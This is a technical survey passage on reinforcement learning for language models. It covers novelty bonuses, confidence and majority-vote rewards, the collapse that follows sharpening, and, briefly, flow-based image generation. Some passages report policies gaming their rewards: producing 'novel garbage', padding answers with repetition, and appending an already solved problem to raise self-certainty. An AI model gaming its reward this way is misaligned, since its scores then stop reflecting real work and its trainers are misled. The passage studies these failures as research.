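The signal measures agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher assigns high probability to a mistake, the policy learns the mistake, and no outcome reward corrects it. Verma's procedure therefore validates the teacher before any distillation. Even a teacher that scores well on the task may not be good enough, because during training it has to continue text that the policy wrote, including text unlike anything it would generate itself. If the policy starts repeating a sentence, for example, the teacher may also assign high probability to the next repetition,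 and the signal is then close to zero where correction is most needed. This signal alone can at best make the policy match the teacher, so a model that is already better than every available teacher needs another source of reward.

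## Rewarding novelty

A novelty bonus is an added reward for outputs or states unlike those seen before. It requires no teacher model, step labels or reference solutions. It can also differ between rollouts that all failed, so it could lead a policy to its first success. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation, because the learner computes the reward from its own experience. It suits problems such as the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player scores nothing until completing a long, exact series of moves.

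Training then maximizes $R + c\,b$, where $R$ is the original reward, $b$ is the bonus and $c$ is its weight. These bonuses are not differences in potential, so they can change which policy is best. Classical bonuses reduce this risk because they shrink as states become familiar, until the original reward dominates again.

### Three measures of novelty

The simplest measure counts visits. If the learner has visited state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, the bonus is

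$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The bonus for the $N$th visit is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus uses a square root because the average of $N$ noisy rewards has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. This makes the bonus largest where the reward estimate is least certain.

Counting fails when there are too many states to visit any of them twice. Curiosity methods instead train a network $f$ to predict what happens next and use its error as the bonus:

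$$b(s_t, a_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers that describes the state. The network improves on transitions it has often seen, so their bonus falls.

Random network distillation, introduced in 2018, does not predict the future at all. It uses a target network $f^\star$ with random weights that never change, and trains a second network $f_\theta$ to reproduce the target's output on every state the learner visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

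$$b(s) = \big\| f_\theta(s) - f^\star(s) \big\|^2$$

The target's outputs are useful, though meaningless in themselves, because the second network reproduces them well only on states similar to those it has trained on.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent in a maze earns a reward for prediction error, and one wall has a television showing random static. No network can predict the next frame, so the error never falls, and the agent earns the most reward by standing in front of the screen. This is the noisy television problem. Random network distillation partly solves it, because a second network predicts the target network's output for a given frame, which is fixed and can be learned. But every frame of static is still a new state, so the bonus fades only once the second network has learned to treat all static alike.

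Text generation has no equivalent of the noisy television unless tools introduce one, such as a web page whose advertisements change at every visit. The greater danger is that the policy can earn the novelty reward by writing random strings of words, because any such string is new.

Ordinary text is nearly always new too. If just 100 tokens in an answer each had two plausible options, the answer would have about $10^{30}$ versions. The policy would almost never write the same version twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Rollouts would then earn the same bonus, and it would cancel out in GRPO.

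Exact counts make every response look new, so a useful bonus needs a rule for treating different texts as the same. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a general-purpose rule. They converted each response into an embedding, a vector meant to capture its meaning, then grouped similar vectors into cells and counted visits to each cell. Most responses landed in the same few cells or their neighbors, so nearly all of them looked familiar.

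### How outcome rewards narrow a model's answers

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested whether ordinary training explores enough without a novelty bonus. It compared how many training problems were solved over the course of training with how many the untrained model solved in the same number of attempts. For example, if a run attempts each problem 16 times per pass through the data, the untrained model gets 160 attempts per problem to match ten passes. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems. Training solved new problems faster at first, but the untrained model eventually overtook it and solved more in total.

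This could not happen if training on one problem had no effect on the others. The policy would then attempt unsolved problems just as the untrained model does, apart from the effect of a weak KL penalty, and would do no worse overall. Song and colleagues conclude that as the policy concentrates on the answers it has found for solved problems, its attempts at unsolved problems also become less varied. Their counts support this conclusion, since the trained policies tried fewer distinct answers than the untrained models did on problems the trained policies had not yet solved.

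Long training can also reverse earlier gains. When the Llama model trained on the harder set, its pass@32 on competition problems fell from 47.4% at its best checkpoint to 36.2% at the end. Its pass@1 fell only from 21.8% to 19.6%.

The same trade-off appears in writing database queries. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama model with GRPO to write SQL queries and tested it on Spider, a collection of questions about databases the model had not trained on. After training, the share of questions it answered correctly in one attempt rose from 69.0% to 74.7%, but the share it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6% to 82.9%.

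### A bonus for rare final answers

Solutions to a mathematics problem can easily be grouped by their final answers. Even over many samples, the models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, so counting them is practical. Song and colleagues therefore add a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$ to the advantage, where $N(x,a)$ is how often the policy has given answer $a$ to problem $x$ during training. Both right and wrong answers earn the bonus. Because the policy could earn it by repeating the same solution with a different number at the end, the update skips the tokens of the final answer and applies only to the reasoning before it.

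A small theoretical model shows when this rule helps. The model has many possible solutions but few possible answers, and the reward depends only on the answer. If learning about one solution reveals nothing about the others, the learner may have to try nearly all of them, however few answers there are. If the learner can use one solution to recognize every other solution with the same answer, the loss from exploring depends only on the number of answers. A language model presumably falls between these two cases.

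With this plain bonus, the policies solved more training problems and tried more answers to the unsolved ones, but test results did not improve consistently. In three of the four combinations of model and training set, the best pass@1 was slightly lower than without the bonus. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages pointless repetition. The classical formula is meant for noisy rewards, which take several visits to measure, but a verifier determines an answer's reward the first time it appears. With this formula, a wrong answer still earns half the full bonus on its fourth appearance.

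Their remedy is to subtract a constant, so that the bonus can become a penalty. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty from the fifth time on:

| Times the policy has given the answer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bonus minus 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.21 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

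For the easier training set, the constant was 1, so no answer earned a positive bonus and the method only penalized repetition.

This version raised the best pass@1 in all four settings, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The results at the end of training, as pass@1 / pass@32, were:

| Model and training set | No bonus | Plain bonus | Bonus minus a constant | Penalty for repeats in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
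| Llama, easier | 21.5 / 39.5 | 23.3 / 42.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, harder | 19.6 / 36.2 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, easier | 38.1 / 59.3 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen, harder | 39.9 / 58.0 | 39.2 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

These are averages of three runs, and some of them varied by more than 3 points between runs, so the smaller gaps mean little.

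Subtracting a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so it is not obvious why it should help. The benefit may come from individual updates, because a penalty pushes the policy away from an answer it has just repeated, while a small positive bonus still pushes towards it. The repaired version also drops the bonus in groups where every answer is correct, because otherwise it would penalize the policy for repeating a right answer. Song and colleagues do not test the two changes separately.

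The version in the last column of the table aims for variety within each group rather than novelty over the whole run. It penalizes each rollout by the share of its group made up of other rollouts with the same answer. If six of eight rollouts agree, each of the six matches five others and loses 5/8. Counting over the whole run could reward a group of eight identical answers if that answer had been rare until then, while the group penalty could favor a policy that gives the same eight different answers on every pass and never tries a ninth. In practice, the policy trained with the group penalty found fewer new answers during training but ended up more varied, which is why it has the highest pass@32 in every row.

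### Other definitions of novelty

Counting final answers works only where answers are short and easy to compare. A summary or a chat reply has no final answer, so *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction error instead. Its method, CD-RLHF, trains a small network to predict how each new token will change the language model's internal representation of the text. The error becomes a reward for that token, added to the reward model's score for the whole reply. Only tokens that were not the policy's most probable choice, about one in five, receive this reward.

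The rewards in this setting are delayed but not rare, and the bonus is meant to increase variety. On a summarization task, ordinary training cut a 2-billion-parameter model's share of distinct word sequences in repeated samples from 0.40 to 0.21. With CD-RLHF the share was 0.28, and the reward model's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.90 under ordinary training. Giving the bonus on every token instead of one in five did not increase variety and lowered the score to 0.88.

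i-MENTOR, a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues, applies the idea of random network distillation to reasoning. Dai and colleagues object that such methods depend on good vector representations of long solutions and complicate training with an extra network. Their own method, CDE, uses signals that are already available. For GRPO, it rewards responses that the policy itself found improbable:

$$b = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

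Rewarding uncertainty favors unfamiliar answers among the correct ones and penalizes confident answers most among the wrong ones. Rewards for certainty have the opposite sign. For PPO, CDE trains several value predictors on different samples of the data and rewards text on which they disagree. In a simplified mathematical setting, this disagreement is equivalent to a count-based bonus.

A policy could earn the first bonus indefinitely by writing improbable text, so CDE caps it at a fraction of the size of the original reward and reduces its weight during training. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO averaged 48.2% on four mathematics tests, and adding the bonus at a constant weight left that average unchanged. Keeping the weight high at first and then dropping it sharply raised the average to 50.6%, while gentler reductions gave 48.7% and 49.7%. For PPO, using four value predictors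 raised the average from 46.5% to 48.5%, and more predictors added almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues return to counts but estimate them with a network, so that similar texts share a count. Their method, MERCI, uses an idea from 2023. Whenever a state appears, the software flips a coin, scored +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the result. The flips are random, so the best the network can do is output the average of the flips it has seen for that state. After one visit that average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After $n$ visits the square averages $1/n$, because the flips increasingly cancel out. The squared output therefore estimates one over the count. MERCI uses 20 coins to make the estimate less noisy.

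The raw estimates rewarded unhelpful novelty, including needless blocks of Python code. MERCI therefore keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in each answer, discards isolated ones, and filters out material such as repetition, irrelevant code and strange characters. On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% accuracy with MERCI, compared with 40.5% with GRPO. On the database questions, MERCI raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0% in one attempt and success within 16 attempts from 82.9% to 85.6%. The 16-attempt gain recovered less than a quarter of what GRPO had lost.

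ExTra, a method by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compares embeddings directly instead of sorting them into cells. A correct solution with embedding $z$ earns

$$b = 1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z, z')$$

where $z'$ ranges over the embeddings of recent solutions to the same problem and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A solution that closely paraphrases an earlier one therefore earns almost nothing. ExTra adds this bonus after GRPO has normalized the rewards, so the division by the standard deviation cannot inflate or shrink it.

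With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this bonus raised average pass@1 on six mathematics tests from 47.1% to 51.1%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed problems from partial solutions that the policy wrote with little uncertainty, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. Hu and colleagues also tested the full method with two other measures of novelty. Counting four-token sequences instead of using embeddings lowered pass@1 only slightly, to 51.0%, but lowered pass@16 to 68.2%. Rewarding improbable text, much as CDE does, gave the lowest scores on both. This suggests that rewarding new wording helps less than rewarding new approaches. Computing the embeddings added about 200 seconds to every training step, though.

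Embeddings may have worked in ExTra but failed for Dai and colleagues because ExTra only compares solutions to the same problem and uses exact distances, so small differences still matter.

### Which rollouts earn the bonus

These methods differ as much in whom they pay as in what they call novel. The last column of this table follows from their formulas when every wrong answer has a reward of 0:

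| Method | What counts as novel | Which rollouts can earn it | Effect in a zero-reward group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A final answer rarely given before | Right and wrong | Favors rare wrong answers |
| CDE, for GRPO | A response the policy found improbable | Right and wrong, up to a cap | None |
| MERCI | Text with a low estimated count | Right and wrong, up to a cap | None |
| ExTra | A solution unlike recent ones | Right only | None |

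CDE caps its bonus at a fraction of the original reward, so the bonus is 0 when the reward is 0. If wrong answers score −1, the bonus can still distinguish one failure from another. MERCI caps its bonus at a fraction of the advantage. If that fraction were 20%, the bonus could raise an advantage of +1.73 to at most +2.08, and one of −0.58 to at most −0.46. When every rollout fails, every advantage is 0, so the bonus is also 0.

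Restricting the bonus to right answers prevents a policy from earning rewards for nonsense. The bonus also supplies the signal that GRPO lacks when every rollout succeeds. If seven solutions closely resemble earlier ones and the eighth uses a new method, ExTra reinforces the eighth most. But such a bonus cannot guide the policy to its first success on a problem. At best it helps indirectly, because if a loss of variety spreads from solved to unsolved problems, a gain in variety may spread as well.

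A bonus for failures has the opposite strengths. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong. Five give an answer the policy has now given 25 times, and three give answers it has never given before. After subtracting 0.5, the five receive −0.3 each and the three receive +0.5 each, so the policy moves away from its usual mistake. However, it could keep receiving +0.5 forever by giving a different wrong number each time, as in the noisy television problem.

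Song and colleagues tested such guidance on 996 problems that the Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The model solved more of them during training with either the repaired bonus or the group penalty than with GRPO, a larger advantage than on easier problems. But training on this set did not meaningfully improve test results, with or without a bonus, possibly because a policy that tries many different answers sometimes reaches the right one by luck, and the verifier then rewards whatever reasoning came before it.

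### Novelty in an agent's searches

An agent can be rewarded for novelty in what its tools return. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. In one version, a rollout earned an extra reward of 0.1 if it retrieved a combination of paragraphs that no other rollout in the batch did. The bonus did not help, but the run was cut short, so this is weak evidence against novelty bonuses for agents.

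The task also left little for a novelty bonus to improve, because each question came with only ten paragraphs and the same query always returned the same text. Zhai and colleagues found that training without a bonus mainly improved how the agent used the text it retrieved, with less effect on what it searched for. A bonus for unusual searches would then target the behavior that contributed less to the improvement.

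Ordinary training also did not narrow this agent as it did the mathematics models. On questions that required one search to find out what to search for next, the untrained model solved 77 of 100 at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained agent solved 81. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained model had missed, and missed one that it had solved. This difference could easily be chance, but it shows no sign of the loss that Song and colleagues measured.

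### What the bonus can damage

Too large a novelty bonus harms performance even on the task it is meant to help. Hu and colleagues gave their bonus only to correct solutions, but when they made it five times as large, average pass@1 fell to 41.6%, below the 47.1% of plain GRPO.

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) computed a novelty bonus by applying random network distillation to the model's internal representations of each solution. When every rollout could earn the bonus, training became unstable, because the policy could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to correct solutions, which also guaranteed that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one.

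Even this version did slightly worse than training without a bonus. The comparison used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward and lets improbable tokens gain probability faster. Adding the bonus to DAPO lowered average pass@1 on five mathematics tests by 0.4 to 0.6 points for three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The solutions became more varied in both wording and final answers, but this did not help the models solve more problems.

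The bonus also reduced abilities that the training never tested. The policy scored lower than the model it started from on benchmarks of general knowledge, logic puzzles and following instructions. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a reward for mathematics covers only a small part of what a language model knows. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn the full reward, so training would neither reveal nor repair the loss. They describe the drops as modest and suspect that longer runs would cause larger ones.

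### Separate models for exploring and learning

Their remedy, Exploration-Distillation, gives the two jobs to different models. An explorer starts from the base model and trains with the novelty bonus. The method then selects the explorer's shortest solution to each problem that is correct, complete and free of repetitive loops, and keeps at most 500 in all. A student, which also starts from the base model, first learns to imitate these solutions and then trains with DAPO, with correctness as the only reward. The explorer is not used after that, so what it has forgotten does not matter.

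The extended version repeats this cycle for several rounds, each starting from the previous round's student. Several explorers can also work in parallel within a round. The weight of the bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

To keep the comparison fair, Punjwani and Goldblum gave each method 300 reinforcement learning steps. Exploration-Distillation spent 200 of them on explorers and 100 on students, however many there were. One extra baseline ran DAPO for 1,200 steps. The figures are average pass@1 / pass@64 on the five tests:

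| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, 1,200 steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

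One round did better than DAPO run for four times as many steps, and the student did not lose its general abilities. The budget excludes the imitation stage, which is only two passes over at most 500 solutions per round.

Each part of the procedure seems to be necessary. On the 2024 AIME problems, the smallest model scored 50.0% with DAPO and 52.8% with one full round. Removing either the filter or the student's own reinforcement learning lowered the score to 49.8%. The choice of novelty measure mattered less. Two alternatives based on distances between representations averaged 47.4% and 48.1% on the five tests, compared with 48.9% for random network distillation and 45.6% for DAPO.

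A strong bonus for the explorer can make the student's answers more varied, but too strong a bonus makes them less varied. In 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the untrained model gave 8.9 different answers on average. With a bonus weight of 0.75, the explorer gave 14.4 and its student 10.0. With a weight of 2, the explorer gave 23.6 but its student only 7.9, fewer than the untrained model it had started from.

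The paper's tables do not include an explorer trained without a bonus. Such a run would show how much of the gain comes from novelty and how much from imitating short, correct solutions before a fresh round of training. Imitation is worth considering as an explanation because DeepSeek used a similar cycle without a novelty bonus for R1, fine-tuning its base model on correct solutions from an earlier reinforcement learning run.

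## Rewarding the model's own confidence

Researchers use the term "intrinsic reward" both for novelty bonuses, which reward a policy for surprising outputs, and for confidence rewards, which do the opposite by rewarding certainty. One common confidence reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens. CDE's novelty bonus for GRPO is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

A confidence reward is based on the model's own probabilities or on agreement among its samples, so it requires no verifier, reward model or reference answer.

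### Three ways to measure confidence

Let $p_t$ be the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$ of a response of $T$ tokens, and let $|V|$ be the size of the vocabulary. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$r_{\text{SC}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(v)\big)$$

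Negative entropy penalizes uncertainty directly:

$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

The two can disagree, as a vocabulary of four tokens shows:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 3.57 | −0.70 |

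Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. In the last row, the model splits its probability between two options and still gets the highest self-certainty.

Majority agreement compares whole answers. The policy answers the same question $N$ times, and each rollout earns

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common of } a_1, \dots, a_N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

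where $a_i$ is its final answer. This works for numbers but not for essays or programs, where two good answers rarely match.

Confidence rewards can score responses without a verifier. The scores are rarely identical across all rollouts, so even a group of eight failures can give a gradient. Self-certainty and entropy can also be computed at every token, although most methods average them into one score per response. But these rewards don't use the correct answer, so they add no information from outside the model. In a group of failures, they can only favor the responses the model was most confident in or the answers it gave most often.

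### Majority voting on two problems

Suppose a policy solves one problem in 60% of its samples. On a second problem, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. With enough samples, majority voting rewards the right answer to the first problem and the wrong answer to the second.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens next. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy for the current reward gives that answer the probability

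$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and shrinks all other answers in proportion. With $\beta = 1.44$ the factor is 2. If training reaches this policy in every round and then votes again, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Problem 1, right answer | Problem 2, wrong answer | Problem 2, right answer |
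|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% |
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.06% |

The model becomes nearly certain of its answer to both problems, but its answer to the second is wrong. By then, the sampled answers in nearly every group agree, so GRPO's advantages are 0 and training on that problem cannot correct the mistake.

A softer vote, which rewards each answer by the share of samples with the same meaning, does not help. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* lists this as the reward used by EMPO, the method of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025). On the second problem, the right answer would earn 0.3, below the average reward of 0.34, so it would still become less probable.

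Taking more samples makes the second problem worse. With eight samples, the right answer would win the first vote by luck about 26% of the time, but with 64 samples it would win only about 3% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by a wrong majority in the policy's own distribution from those caused by chance variation in the sample. More rollouts reduce only the chance variation. A wrong majority generally can't be detected without outside supervision, because a wrong answer can win the vote as decisively as a right one.

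### The sharpening theorem

He et al. prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and each update moves $p$ at least a fixed fraction of the way to $p'$. The final policy produces only solutions that end in the initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. They call this sharpening because training raises the probability of the answer that the model already gave most often.

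The proof also measures the KL penalty from the current policy in each round. If the penalty were measured from the starting model instead, the two problems above would get no worse after round 1. This matters little at typical settings, because $\beta = 0.005$ makes the factor $e^{200}$, and a single round would already make the model nearly certain.

To check the assumptions, they trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to about 99% at the fiftieth.

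For most other confidence rewards, the paper only sketches a proof. The sketch assumes that more probable responses earn higher rewards, which is not true of self-certainty.

### The early successes

The first results were strong. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test questions without the answers, rewarding each response whose answer matched the majority vote among the model's own responses. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

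After the same kind of training, single answers from this model were right 68.1% of the time, whereas a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained model was right only 50.8% of the time. (He and colleagues label this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one in *TTRL* for AMC, another competition.) The majority answer must have changed on some problems, because accuracy could not have passed 50.8% if training had only made the model more likely to give its initial majority answers. The change probably happened because training on one problem also affects the answers to others.

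Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaces the verifier's reward in GRPO with self-certainty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH problems and tested it on mathematics (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
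| Verifier | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward came close to training with the verifier in mathematics and did much better in programming, which neither run had trained on. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found the same pattern. However, the Intuitor model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 36.9% to 24.5%, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found almost no change.

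*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reported gains comparable to reinforcement learning after training a model for a few steps to reduce its entropy on a single unlabeled example. One example without an answer cannot teach much mathematics, and the paper attributes the gains to restructuring the model's existing knowledge.

### Rise and fall

He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 competition problems. Training with a majority-vote reward at first matched or beat training with the true answers on three competition tests, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five confidence rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Performance eventually declined in nearly every run. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through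 the data.

This pattern explains much of the early success. At the start of training, confidence usually goes with correctness, so sharpening helps. Many early experiments also ended before the decline or used very few problems. One pass through Intuitor's 7,500 problems takes only about 59 updates, and AIME 2024 has 30 questions.

Rewarding confidence corrected few answers when He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. The reward was the average log-probability of the model's responses. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing answer.

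Sharpening a model on wrong answers can still improve its answers to other problems. In six further runs, each on a problem where the model's most confident response was usually wrong, two other problems went from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved when trained on directly, so they were unusually favorable test cases.

### Different rewards fail in different ways

In these experiments, performance declined slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers very short, because every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer is about 13,000 times as probable as a 100-token answer. Rewarding negative entropy or the average log-probability led to repetition instead. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has an average log-probability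 of −0.105, but adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.999 each raises the average to −0.011.

Averaging over length does not always lead to longer answers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with four confidence rewards, all averaged over length. Within 100 steps, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while training with a verifier shortened them to about 5,300. The best confidence reward reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, slightly above the verifier's 15.4% at step 100, but results for all four then leveled off or declined. The model trained on self-certainty scored 9.3% by step 200.

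The model had become more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so its confidence was a poorer guide to correctness. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where Intuitor separated right from wrong answers better than GRPO did. The task and the length of training may explain part of the difference.

Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current policy. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model instead, the policy learned within about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, much as Rahman and colleagues' policy did with a learned reward model. Computing self-certainty with the current policy prevented this in the 3-billion-parameter runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training with the original settings failed from the start, and the policy again turned to unrelated problems. A simpler prompt, a lower learning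 rate and more rollouts fixed this.

### When collapse comes

In experiments by He and colleagues, training settings strongly affected when the model collapsed. Splitting each batch into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps. Using 32 rollouts per problem caused it within 180 steps, while runs with eight rollouts lasted the whole pass through the data. These results conflict with their conclusion that the timing depends on the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, and not on engineering choices.

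Whether training collapses also depends on the model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a similar-sized Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout. But when Jin and colleagues trained that same model on programming with other confidence rewards, it collapsed within about 100 steps. How well confidence matches correctness therefore seems to depend on the task and the reward as well as the model.

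He and colleagues used the collapse as a diagnostic test. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards agreed with the true ones. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted a larger gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the ranking stayed fairly stable when they changed the settings. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say it needs no correct answers, but checking the rewards' accuracy requires them.

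### Small datasets and test-time training

He and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model's behavior only locally. The KL divergence from the starting model supports this: it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

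This makes test-time training, in which a model practices on the questions it has to answer, a natural use for confidence rewards. Training with majority voting on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on them and on AIME 2024, and neither gain collapsed. Scores on both tests rose even when He and colleagues trained on 32 other problems chosen because the model's initial majority answer was wrong. The model still settled on wrong answers to those 32, so the training was safe only in that these errors did not carry over to the two tests.

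In programming, test-time training delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, and responses collapsed around step 70. This may be compatible with the mathematics results, because 279 is between the training set sizes that were stable and those that were unstable there.

### Confidence alongside a correctness reward

Some methods keep a verifier and use confidence only to adjust its reward. *ERR+* (2026) observes that entropy drops more often and more sharply during reasoning in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. It adds a capped bonus for these drops to the correctness reward, and describes them as meaningful only in combination with correctness. SEED-GRPO (2025) adjusts the size of the verifier-based update according to how much the model's answers vary. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning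 for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a reason to make updates smaller when answers vary widely is that variety often signals uncertainty, and large updates can then amplify noise.

These methods differ from pure confidence rewards because the verifier still supplies outside information. On the second problem in the worked example, the verifier would reward the 30% of answers that were right, however common the wrong answer was. Multiplying the update by a positive factor changes its size but not its direction. However, learning is slower on hard problems, where answers tend to vary most.

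Averaging the two signals gives no such protection. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each wrong one has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. If a wrong rollout's confidence advantage is +1.5, the average is +0.46, and training reinforces the error. With equal weights, Zhao and colleagues got 63.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% for GRPO alone.

Using the signals one after the other worked better. One pass with self-certainty followed by one with the verifier reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the verifier. In programming, Jin and colleagues found no such gain. GRPO reached 15.4% from scratch, 15.1% when it started after 50 steps of self-certainty training, and only 12.0% when it started after 105. A short warm-up may therefore save some of the work of writing tests, provided that training switches to the verifier before the model's answers lose their variety.

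## Image and video generation

An image, like a written answer, is scored only when complete. But assigning credit to individual steps is easier in image generators than in language models. Image generators take tens of steps instead of thousands, and they can complete any half-finished image without further randomness, so a reward model can score the effect of each step.

### From noise to a picture

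During training, a diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise added to real pictures. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt.

Flow models, a newer variant, use a simpler path between noise and picture. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) gives the usual formula. If $x_0$ is a clean picture and $x_1$ is noise, both written as lists of numbers, the states between them are

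$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

where $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean picture). The model $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$, called the velocity, from the noisy picture and the prompt $c$. Generation repeatedly takes a step of size $\Delta$:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

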